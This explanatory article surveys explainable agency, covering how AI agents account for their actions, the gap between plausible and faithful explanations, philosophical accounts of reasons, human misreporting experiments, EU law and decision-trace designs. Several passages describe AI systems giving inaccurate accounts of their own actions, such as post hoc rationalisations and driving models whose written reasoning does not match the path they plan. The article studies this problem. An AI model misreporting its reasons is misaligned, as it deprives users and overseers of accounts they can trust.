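# Explainable agency: how AI agents account for their actions, and whether the accounts are true

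## What it means for an agent to explain its actions

Explainable agency is the ability of an AI agent to give, on request, the reasons for what it did. An agent here is a program or machine that pursues goals by acting over time, such as a delivery robot, a character in a computer game or a software assistant that books travel. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) named this ability in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. Explainable agency is part of explainable AI, the wider effort to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people.

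One of their examples is a passenger who wants to know why their self-driving car took an unfamiliar turn. Suppose the car's route planner compared the main road with a side street and chose the side street because a queue had added several minutes to the main road. The car could answer that traffic had built up and the side street was quicker. It could also answer that there is a school on the main road and the side street is safer at this hour. Only the first answer gives the reason for the turn. The planner had no information about schools, so the car would have turned even if there were no school, and without the queue it would have stayed on the main road. But both answers are specific and sensible, and there may well be a school, so the passenger can't tell which answer explains the turn.

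Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes a voice assistant, based on Google's Gemini, for the company's driverless taxis. Riders can ask it to cool the cabin or tell them the history of a monument. The assistant operates independently of the driving software and has no access to real-time driving data, so if a rider asked why the car had just turned, its answer might sound reasonable but would be a guess.

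### The definition and the four abilities

Langley and colleagues describe agents that take instructions, work with little or no interaction, and afterwards account for what they did. Their model case is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission, then answers a human supervisor's questions in a debriefing. In their definition of the task, the agent starts with background knowledge about the domain and a complex set of objectives that require extended activity. It must produce records of the decisions it made while planning, acting and monitoring, summary reports that people can follow, and answers to questions about particular choices. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) later shortened the definition, writing that a system exhibits explainable agency if it "can provide, on request, the reasons for its activities".

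According to the 2017 account, an agent needs four abilities to explain its actions. One is the ability to explain the choices it made in planning. The taxi, for example, must be able to say which routes it compared, what it expected of each (say, eleven minutes versus fifteen), and why it chose the side street.

The agent must also report what it actually did, at a level of detail that suits the listener. "I took you to the station" and "I braked for a cyclist at the second junction" can both be true reports of the same ride, and the agent should be able to relate either report to the goals and plans it was following.

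The agent must also explain departures from its plans. If the side street turns out to be closed, the car should be able to describe how events differed from the plan, what it did in response, and why. Langley and colleagues also ask that the agent propose courses of action that look better in hindsight, and even discuss what it would have done in other situations.

The remaining ability is to express all this in human concepts. Langley and colleagues require an agent to give its answer in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, but it can store its knowledge in another form. A route planner, for example, may hold only numbers attached to stretches of road. The requirement is reasonable, but translating an accurate record into familiar terms can produce an inaccurate explanation.

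In 2017 they knew of no system that met all four criteria. They also warned that an agent might have all these abilities and still perform poorly, and they wanted evaluation to centre on human judgement. People would rate how clear and suitable the agent's answers are and how much they trust it. A more objective measure would be how well people can predict the agent's behaviour after talking to it.

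### Explaining an agent and explaining a prediction

Most research on explainable AI tries to explain a single output by tying it to the data that went in. For example, a bank's model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a score. When the applicant asks why the score is low, a good answer names the inputs that pulled it down. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review, calls this data-driven explanation. It uses "goal-driven explanation" as another name for explainable agency, the work of building agents and robots that can explain their behaviour to a lay user. The review's search of the decade to 2018 left 62 papers on explainable agency, two of them from 2009 and eighteen from 2018. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) still describes the work on agents as a much smaller body of research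 than the work on data-driven explanation.

Unlike a loan score, an agent's action is a step in a sequence directed at a goal. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent is trying to bring about, such as the passenger's arrival at the station. A belief is something the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, such as that the main road is blocked. A plan is a series of steps towards the goal. An explanation of the turn can therefore cite the intended arrival at the station as well as the earlier traffic data. It can also be wrong in more ways, because the agent may report its goal correctly but its belief incorrectly.

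Some agents have no such parts to report. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes deliberative agents, which plan ahead using a symbolic model of the world, from reactive agents, which have no such model and respond to each situation as it comes. Hybrids are common. Both kinds have a policy, the rule or function that maps an agent's situation to an action. A policy can be a page of readable rules or a trained neural network, which is a very large set of numbers that can, for example, turn a camera image into a steering angle. A neural network policy is opaque, meaning that nobody can read goals, beliefs or rules from its numbers.

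The methods that explain loan scores work less well on agents. In a comparison reported in *From Features to Actions* (2026), attribution methods, which rank a model's inputs by their influence on its output, gave stable rankings for single predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. But they could not reliably diagnose failures in agents' multi-step runs. Scoring the record of each run against a rubric consistently located the breakdowns, and showed that inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as prevalent in failed runs as in successful ones. Finding a fault is a narrower task than giving a reason for an action, but both require examining the whole sequence of steps.

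### Agents built on language models

Much of the current interest in agents concerns those built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on text to produce text. The OECD describes AI agents as systems that sense their surroundings and act on them partly on their own, using tools when a goal requires them. A language-model agent uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is a structured text instruction to do something such as search for flights or edit a file. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this capacity to act directly on connected systems. Its ten principles for managing the risks include auditability and legibility.

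An agent's action may be caused by something that happened many steps earlier. An agent may delete a file because of the user's instruction, a web page it retrieved, a tool's output or a note in its memory. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) therefore examines the whole run rather than only the final response, and allows an explanation to be either one primary cause or a chain of several steps.

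Language-model agents also write a lot of text that looks like explanation. Many produce a chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons, before they answer or act. A decision trace is a record, made while an agent decides, of the options it considered, how it judged them and what it chose. The taxi's log of eleven minutes against fifteen is a decision trace because the taxi used that comparison to choose its street. A chain of thought resembles a decision trace because it is also written before the agent acts, but researchers have to test each model to find out whether the content influences the action.

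If the user asks for reasons later, the model writes a further text, possibly with no access to what produced the action. Such an account, if plausible, is a post hoc rationalisation. People do this too, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) connects plausible explanations with the stories people compose afterwards to justify what they did. Langley grants that human reports are seldom perfect but thinks they often give a real view of the decision. If an agent gives no explanation, the user will make one up, since people readily attribute mental states to robots, as Anjomshoae and colleagues point out. The user's explanation need not match anything inside the machine.

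### Plausible accounts and faithful ones

The two answers about the turn differ in faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a system in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on explanations written by humans, supplies the text. The text will sound right because the second component was trained to produce convincing explanations, but nothing guarantees that it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it, as when a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

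*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable definition of a cause in a street scene. Suppose a car is approaching a green light, with a pedestrian by the crosswalk and a parked vehicle at the side. The light is active because without it, the car's speed, acceleration or heading would now be different. The pedestrian is dormant, having no effect now but able to have one by stepping out. The parked vehicle is a distractor. All three are in plain view, so a fluent description could cite any of them. Across 13 models, the study found no statistical correlation between how well a model answered questions about such causes and how accurately it predicted paths when the scene was hypothetically changed. A sample this small could easily miss a modest correlation, and questions about a scene are not quite the same as questions about a model's own decision. Still, the result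 is a reason not to treat a well-written explanation as evidence of good causal judgement.

The evaluation that Langley and colleagues proposed relies on human judgement, which is a poor way to test whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because that would require already understanding the model, and someone who did would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight was false.

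A false explanation is less likely to pass the more objective of the tests proposed in 2017, which asks people to predict the agent's behaviour. A passenger who believes the story about the school will be surprised the first time the car drives past the school on a clear road. But if the queue and the school run always come at the same hour, the false reason will predict the car's behaviour as well as the true one. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere, and call for assessing how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. This remains difficult because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

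Self-driving research offers a case where an agent's stated reasoning is easy to compare with its actions. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced a family of driving models called Alpamayo, the first of which writes reasoning alongside each planned path, "showing the logic behind each decision". Developers are meant to derive their own systems from these models, which do not run directly in the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the researchers behind the family, warns of reasoning that merely describes the surroundings, with no direct causal link to what the car does. It presents training data designed to link every piece of reasoning to a driving decision.

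In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took scenes in which a model's reasoning committed the car to going left or right, and checked whether its planned path ended on that side. For Alpamayo-1.5, it did in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. For another driving model, AutoVLA, it did in 66 of 74 scenes on the same dataset and 187 of 202 on a second one. The measure is crude because it uses only the path's endpoint, even if the car moves right around an obstacle and then comes back. AutoVLA's high score also does not establish that its reasoning is faithful, because deleting that reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler moved the path more than rewriting the decision stated in it. The presence of some text seems to have mattered more than most of what the text said.

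An account can therefore be consistent with an action without giving the reason for it. In 2019, Langley asked whether plausible post hoc rationalisations are acceptable when nobody can interpret an agent's decision procedure, or whether people should insist on genuine insight into why the agent acted. In his example, a self-driving car that swerves into another vehicle should be able to explain that this was the only way to avoid hitting an unexpected jaywalker. Suppose that a neural network nobody can interpret steered the car, and that a separate program wrote the explanation from the video. The explanation would fit the video, and an insurer might well accept it, but it might not be the reason the network swerved.

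## What makes an explanation of an action legitimate

Langley holds that an account is reasonable only if it gives genuine insight into why the agent acted. A story composed from the video does not count, however well it fits. His conclusion about how people should build agents is harder to defend. Both claims depend on what makes something the reason for an action, a question philosophers debated long before self-driving cars existed.

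### What moved the agent, what favours the act and what caused it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action from reasons for which someone acts, and both from reasons that merely explain what happened. In one example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it, but a corrupt minister may introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she defends the tax by citing obesity, everything she says may be true, but she will still have concealed why she acted.

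Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Nothing counts in favour of the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains what he does.

The same distinctions apply to the taxi. Suppose a faulty traffic sensor wrongly reports a queue on the main road, and the car turns into the side street. The turn saves no time, so the actual traffic is not a reason to make it. The car turns to avoid a queue that exists only in its data. The sensor fault causes the turn, but it is not the car's reason, because the planner does not take the sensor's condition into account. An engineer would want to know about the fault, but a passenger who asks why the car turned should be told that it believed the main road was congested. That account is faithful, although the belief is mistaken.

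In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) analyses a reason as an attitude in favour of some kind of action, paired with a belief that a particular action is of that kind. For example, a person may want light in the room and believe that flipping the switch will turn on the light. His central observation is that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that reason being why they did it.

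Suppose someone vacuums the house early in the morning. She will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may recognise both as reasons but act on only one, so a list of her reasons doesn't show which one she acted on. According to Davidson, the reason that explains her action is the one that caused it.

Davidson also held that reasons are mental states, which is now a minority view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many philosophers would say that Othello's reason was the supposed infidelity, not his belief in it. Whichever kind of thing a reason is, someone can have one reason and act on another.

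An action can also have effects that the agent's reason does not cover. In one of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He did one thing, and his reason explains it as turning on the light but not as alerting the prowler. Suppose a software agent deletes a folder to free up disk space, and the folder held the only copy of someone's thesis. If the owner asks why it destroyed the thesis, the accurate answer is that it did not know the thesis was there and had no reason to destroy it, so any reason it offered would be made up.

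Davidson later acknowledged that something can cause an action without being the reason for it. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, which would not have happened without them, but they were not his reason for letting go because he did not choose to let go. A reason has to produce the action in the right way, through the agent's choice, and there is no agreed definition of "the right way".

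### Does a true account require a transparent agent?

Langley argues that an account of an agent's action is reasonable only if it gives genuine insight into why the agent acted. Agents should therefore make decisions in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate. Many well-established AI methods work this way, but opaque policies learned from large training sets do not, so Langley concludes that such policies will not suffice.

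The demand for genuine insight follows from Davidson's observation if the listener wants to know why the agent acted, but listeners sometimes want something else. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) discusses a neural network that scores how similar two pictures are. Most people could not follow how it arrives at the score, but the system can show the user both pictures and let her judge their similarity. This is sufficient under a theory that treats explanation as giving people the knowledge they request. Seeing the pictures helps her decide whether to accept the score, but she does not learn whether the network compared the faces or the backgrounds, so she cannot predict how it will score the next pair.

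The argument that an agent must be transparent for its accounts to be true is weaker. People can establish by experiment that an account is true, even if nobody can read the workings of the system it describes. Engineers could restore the taxi's network to its state before the turn, remove the queue from its input and see whether the car still turns. Then they could put the queue back and remove the school. If the car turns only when there is a queue, whether or not there is a school, the answer about traffic is right.

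Experiments like this take more work than reading a log, because someone must have saved the inputs and someone must think of the right factor to change. They may also produce only a list of influential inputs, with no information about the options the agent compared. Langley's definition also requires the agent itself to provide its reasons, whereas here the engineers provide them. These are good reasons to prefer a transparent agent, particularly where nobody is likely to run the experiment, but they do not make a well-tested account of an opaque agent illegitimate.

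Langley can rule out all learned policies only by also assuming that nobody can recover a true account of them. That is an empirical claim, and it may hold for some networks but not others, especially as there is some evidence that learned networks can plan.

Transparency does not guarantee a good account. Rosenfeld and Richardson treat as transparent decision trees, especially small ones, which reach a result through a series of simple questions. A tree with fifty thousand branches can be inspected, but a layperson could not follow it.

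### People misreport their reasons too

The strongest reply to Langley is that people do not meet his standard either. He grants that their reports are imperfect, but experiments suggest that they can be much worse than that.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, ran what looked like a consumer survey in shops. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People tended to choose the rightmost pair, preferring it to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it. A survey of 378 people with four different nightgowns also found that position affected the choice.

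In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the word pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some target words, many more students reported being influenced than the cues could have affected.

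People also cited influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. This suggests that both groups relied on a common idea of what moves readers, and that the students who had read the passage learned nothing from introspection that the others could not have guessed.

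Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their studies are therefore poor evidence of how often people misreport their reasons in general. The studies concern quick judgements with subtle influences, whereas a person who has spent an evening comparing holiday prices may well know why they chose Portugal.

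In an experiment published in *Science* in 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 volunteers pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of each volunteer's fifteen trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead. Volunteers noticed the switch at the time in 13% of cases. Counting those who later said they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. Many of the rest explained a choice they had not made. Some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had, so those details cannot have been the reason for the original choice.

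The effect has become known as choice blindness. In a follow-up paper, *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed. They thought it was perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no empirical research programme was continuing its work.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual lesson of the stocking study, that people are unreliable when they introspect about deciding. It argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and introspection with reasoning and looking back. A shopper might report correctly that she compared the stockings and that the last pair seemed finest, without knowing that its position made it seem so. Her belief about the quality would be false but would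 still have moved her, as Othello's belief about Desdemona moved him. Her answer would be sincere and accurate as far as it went, but it would leave out the position, which determined her choice.

The explanations in the choice-blindness experiment are harder to interpret as merely incomplete, because a volunteer who cites the earrings on a face he rejected is giving a false reason for his choice.

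### Is it a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that many demands for transparent algorithms set a higher standard than society sets for people. A judge or loan officer explains a decision by citing beliefs, goals and considerations, and nobody asks them to describe the neural activity behind it. Zerilli and colleagues think a similar level of explanation should generally be enough from a machine.

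This is a good argument against demanding that an agent disclose every step of its computation, but it doesn't justify accepting false reasons, which we don't accept from people either. If a loan officer says he refused a woman a loan because of her debts, but the records show that he approved men with larger debts, people conclude that he lied or deceived himself. Employers and courts check testimony against documents and other witnesses because they know that people misreport their reasons.

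Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) replied directly to the double-standard argument in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*. They defend a double standard and describe situations in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, applying their argument to automated transport, among other areas. Machines are also easier to check. Researchers can't have a shopper choose from the same stockings again, in a different order and with no memory of the first choice, but engineers can often run a very similar test on a program. A person's misreport concerns one person's choice, while a single driving model may control thousands of cars and produce the same false account for all of them.

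The stocking study shows how an outsider can explain a system that cannot explain itself. Nisbett and Wilson could not read their participants' brains, and the participants could not tell them what had happened, so the researchers found the influence of position by comparing choices. But the result concerns the group. Some people who chose the last pair would presumably have chosen it anyway, and the experiment cannot identify them. An agent has to explain a particular turn, which is why a saved record of its inputs for that turn is so valuable.

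### Justifying an action is a different task

Langley wants agents to be able to defend their actions as well as explain them. He uses the term "justified agency" to mean that an agent follows society's norms and explains its actions by referring to them. These norms include laws, orders, moral principles and customs such as waiting in a queue.

Langley gives the example of a man driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to the hospital. The driver speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and drives on the sidewalk, but takes care not to hit other cars or lose control. Afterwards he explains that he believed his friend's life was in danger, and that getting to the hospital quickly mattered more than politeness or traffic law. He justifies breaking several norms by appealing to another that he thinks outranks them. Langley wants self-driving cars to be able to justify their actions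 in the same way, eventually even in civil suits.

Langley hypothesizes that an agent that can already explain its decisions and follow norms will need no additional machinery to justify its actions. Norms would enter its planning much as goals do, and the agent would weigh them when they conflict. To test this, researchers could give a simulated driver both abilities, check whether its justifications are acceptable, and then remove one ability at a time. Langley admits that the hypothesis could fail, for instance if norms need richer explanations than goals do.

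In his design, a justification is also an explanation, because the agent must consider the norms while it plans and store them with the record of its decision. Other designs separate the two. Rosenfeld and Richardson define a justification as an account of why a decision is correct, which need not explain how the system made it. A program could therefore produce excellent justifications for a system that nobody can interpret.

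Suppose the driver loves speed and would have run the red lights even with a healthy passenger. His friend's life was still in danger, and driving fast was still defensible. Every statement in his defence could be true except the claim that he drove that way because of the danger. That may not matter much if the only issue is whether the journey was acceptable, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to lend him a car. The same goes for an agent that exceeded its authority on an occasion when this happened to help. A good justification can show the agent's operators that the outcome was acceptable, but they need the real reason to know what the agent is likely to do on other occasions.

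### Credit for predicting and credit for explaining

People may also trust an account because it predicts behaviour. Wang (2026) argues in the position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that researchers often give this predictive success too much credit. The paper is about language models' accounts of human decisions, such as choosing between two gambles, rather than models' accounts of their own actions.

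Wang credits a model with prediction if it matches what people choose, and with generating rationales if it writes coherent, psychologically informed accounts of those choices. Wang credits it with explanation only if there is evidence that the account tracks what actually produced or shaped the choice. Proposing a mechanism worth testing falls in between, and Wang calls this explanatory hypothesis generation.

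Suppose a model predicts people's choices between gambles and writes that they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The prediction could be right for other reasons, since a general dislike of risk, or attention to the most striking outcome, can lead to many of the same choices. A program could also write the same rationale after seeing the choices, by adding textbook vocabulary. Wang would have the researchers specify the mechanism, then change what counts as a loss or offer gambles for which the rival mechanisms predict different choices. If the explanation passes, the result supports it, but only for that kind of task and the population tested.

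Wang runs no new experiments, and the proposal sets no numerical threshold for success. The suitable measure depends on the claim. Measuring where people look might suit a claim about attention but would not help in a study of old policy decisions. The reasoning still applies to an agent's account of itself. If the explanation about the school correctly predicts the taxi's turns, that justifies testing it on a day when the school is closed, but not yet believing it.

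Wang also answers the argument that people misreport too. Cognitive scientists treat people's accounts of their decisions as data whose value depends on how it was collected, not as direct access to the causes. Wang thinks that accounts written by language models call for the same caution.

### What the law asks for

European law already requires some accounts to describe what really happened. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided by the EU Court of Justice in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract at ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitled her to meaningful information about the logic involved. The court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.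 Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, and experiments can establish this even for an opaque model. The EU AI Act, which starts to apply in stages, contains a related right in Article 86. People who suffer significant adverse effects from certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems are entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither the judgment nor Article 86 forbids opaque models.

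### Criteria for a legitimate explanation

These arguments support a standard that is less strict than Langley's about how an agent works but just as strict about whether its account is true.

- The stated reason made a difference to the action. Usually this means that without it the agent would have acted otherwise. Where two reasons were each sufficient, taking away one changes nothing, so a test has to take away both. The reason must also have worked through the agent's choice, unlike the climber's wish to be rid of the weight.
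- Nothing decisive is missing. The shopper who praises the stockings and does not mention their position fails here, even if she is sincere.
- The account answers the question that the listener asked. "The side street is safer" may be a good reply to "was that turn acceptable?" and a false one to "why did you turn?"
- Someone can test it. The account has to imply that the agent would have acted differently in some situation that people can set up or look for in the records.
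- The listener can understand it. A complete printout of the route planner's calculations would satisfy an engineer, but the passenger needs to hear that there was a queue on the main road.

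## Recording decisions as they are made

An agent can best give a true account of a past decision if it kept a record while deciding. Langley divides the work into four steps. The agent generates the content of an explanation as it chooses, stores that content, retrieves the parts relevant to a question, and communicates no more than the listener needs. In 2019 he listed all four as open research problems, although earlier systems had managed parts of them.

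### Four steps from a choice to an answer

Suppose a delivery robot leaves a pharmacy at 14:05 with medicine that a customer needs by 14:30. Its planner finds three routes and scores each one as the expected journey time in minutes plus two points for every road crossing. The canal path has the lowest score, so the robot takes it. Four minutes later, before it has crossed any roads, its camera detects a barrier. Both other routes now start with a four-minute trip back to the pharmacy. The robot rescores them, goes through the park and arrives at 14:27.

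Generating the content takes little extra effort here, because the planner already compares the routes and only has to keep the results. The same is true of the choice at the barrier.

The robot stores both choices in an episodic memory, which holds particular events from the agent's own past. A street map, by contrast, is general knowledge. Langley and colleagues want this memory to contain the states, actions and values that the agent considered, what it then did, any surprises that made it change its plan, and its reasons for preferring some options. They compare the contents to the think-aloud protocols that psychologists collect by asking people to voice their thoughts while solving a problem. The robot's record might look like this:

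| | 14:05 | 14:09 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver medicine by 14:30 | Deliver medicine by 14:30 |
| Belief | All routes are open | Canal path is closed (barrier on camera) |
| High Street | 8 minutes, 4 crossings, score 16 | 12 minutes, 4 crossings, score 20 |
| Canal path | 9 minutes, 1 crossing, score 11 | Unavailable |
| Park | 14 minutes, no crossings, score 14 | 18 minutes, no crossings, score 18 |
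| Choice | Canal path | Park |

The customer asks, "Why did you come through the park instead of along High Street?" Both entries mention the park, but the robot rejected it at 14:05 and chose it at 14:09, so a keyword search for "park" could return the wrong entry. Langley therefore wants agents to index each memory when they store it, and to turn each question into cues for finding the right memory. In this case, the useful cue is that the robot chose the park. For agents with explicit goals and beliefs, an algorithm can then work out the answer from the record.

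The robot could reply that a barrier had closed the canal path, and that High Street has four road crossings while the park has none. The customer doesn't need the scores, but an engineer could calculate from the same entry that the robot would have taken High Street if each crossing had added less than 1.5 points.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a similar design for a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. All the rover's sensor data goes to the part of the system that makes the main decisions. That part also stores the data, the beliefs it formed and the plans they triggered, so it can explain why an obstacle sent the rover to a different waypoint. They had not yet built the system, but they give a good reason for the design. The behaviour of a component that operates separately from the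 parts that decide and explain will be difficult to explain, a problem that Waymo's voice assistant has.

### Replaying rules and re-running decisions

Expert systems were programs that answered specialist questions, such as how much of a drug to give a patient, often by applying a large set of rules. Some early ones explained their answers by replaying the steps that had led to them. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, describes how confusing this could be, using as one example a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in too large a dose. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the program reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The list entries were bookkeeping, and the report only implied the important point, that the program would reduce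 the dose.

In 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud, which he tried to answer himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. Replaying the program's steps could not have provided that justification.

According to Langley and colleagues, such replays led Swartout and Moore to call for more sophisticated explanation facilities in 1993. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, had already argued that an explanation needs definitions, facts about the subject and knowledge of how to solve problems, as well as a history of the program's steps. They also insisted that explanations come directly from the knowledge the system uses to solve problems. Explanations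 that programmers write in advance may no longer be true after the program is changed.

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that explained the actions of a simulated fighter pilot. Whenever the pilot program made a decision that its developers had marked as explainable, Debrief recorded the decision and whatever had changed in the situation since the previous record. A typical run produced several hundred of these records, whereas a full replay would have had to cover more than 6,000 rule applications.

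To explain to a user why the pilot had started using its weapons, Debrief reconstructed the situation from memory and reran the decision with the flight simulator disconnected, to confirm that the pilot program would make the same choice. It then removed facts about the situation one at a time. If the program chose a different action without a particular fact, that fact had mattered. Explaining the weapons decision took seven of these altered runs. Debrief's answer listed the facts that had mattered and added that, in slightly different circumstances, the pilot might have flown closer to the enemy aircraft.

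Debrief was therefore running an intervention test on its own agent, changing one thing at a time to see whether the action changed. This is much better evidence about the agent's reasons than a replay of its rules, but Johnson acknowledges that Debrief could miss a decision that depended on something being absent. Removing one fact at a time also cannot identify two facts if either alone was enough to produce the action. Johnson reports that US Naval Reserve fighter pilots found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's performance, though he gives no figures. The pilots often wanted to question the beliefs that Debrief cited, so he added a way to ask about those too.

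van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe a US Army training game whose player commands about 120 simulated soldiers. The game logged every shot, every new unit or task, and every later change to them. After a mission, the player could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about his platoon. These covered its mission, its progress, how it was organised, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition remained.

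Most of these questions are about what the platoon was doing, and the answers give little idea of why. Langley credits both systems with answering counterfactual questions, but van Lent and colleagues write that their system, unlike Debrief, ran no "what if" simulations. Langley's main criticism is that both systems linked actions to objectives but did not explain why one activity was preferable to another, which the delivery robot's scores would explain.

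Early versions of the game also answered questions about smaller groups of soldiers. The developers removed these questions, partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Developers may be reluctant to show users an accurate explanation if it exposes a fault.

### What a decision trace leaves out

The robot's record shows that each road crossing added two points but not why the designer chose that number. She may have studied accident statistics or copied the figure from an older model. Swartout compares this to following a cake recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. In the training game, a platoon always secured the perimeter of a building before attacking it. The game could not explain why, because its developers had programmed the order of the tasks but not the reason for it.

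The robot's account is faithful even without the designer's reason, because the penalty for crossings did determine the choice. But the record alone is not enough to judge whether the penalty is sensible. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore attribute the limited explanations of existing systems to a failure to represent the knowledge and reasoning behind their design.

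Swartout's solution was to have another program write the digitalis adviser. This program started from medical facts and general principles, such as lowering the dose for a patient with a condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects. It also recorded how each step in the adviser served a broader goal, so the system could look up the reason for a step. Van Lent and colleagues suggested a similar planner that would derive their soldiers' tactics from first principles. This approach works well if people know the principles and can write them down. It would not help explain a crossing penalty that an engineer had found by trial and error.

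A record also can't include options that the agent never considered. Suppose the customer asks why the robot didn't cut through a supermarket car park that was missing from its map. The true answer is that the robot didn't consider it. Engineers could add the car park to the map, run the choice again and perhaps find that the robot still chooses the park. That result would be useful to know, but it would be a post hoc rationalisation if the robot gave it as the reason for its original choice.

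Luckcuck and colleagues propose a "dry run" to answer a related question. A safety inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint, and the system tests the instruction without moving the rover. It finds that the waypoint is too close to a drum of waste. This answers the inspector's question, but it may not explain why the rover didn't go there yesterday.

Records can also be too long to use easily. A mission in the training game lasted between 30 minutes and two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of log entries. The developers wrote rules to pick out nine types of event, including casualties, first contact with the enemy, and the start and end of platoon tasks. The game marked these on a timeline for the player. The filter makes the log usable, but the timeline might omit a commander's damaging decision to leave a platoon where it was.

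### The logs of language-model agents

The log of a language-model agent typically contains messages, tool calls and their results. If such an agent planned the medicine delivery, its log might contain the pharmacy's request, a call to a mapping tool, the three routes the tool returned, and a command sending the robot along the canal path. If nobody has altered the log, it is an exact record of what the agent did and what the tools returned. It shows that the agent received information about High Street, but not whether the agent compared High Street with the canal path.

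| What the record should contain | What the agent's log contains |
|---|---|
| Actions | The exact tool calls, in order |
| The situation at the time | The messages and tool results the agent had received |
| Surprises | Any that appeared in a message or tool result |
| Options considered | Only those the model wrote down |
| How the agent judged each option | Only what the model wrote about it |
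| Reason for the choice | At most the model's own statement |

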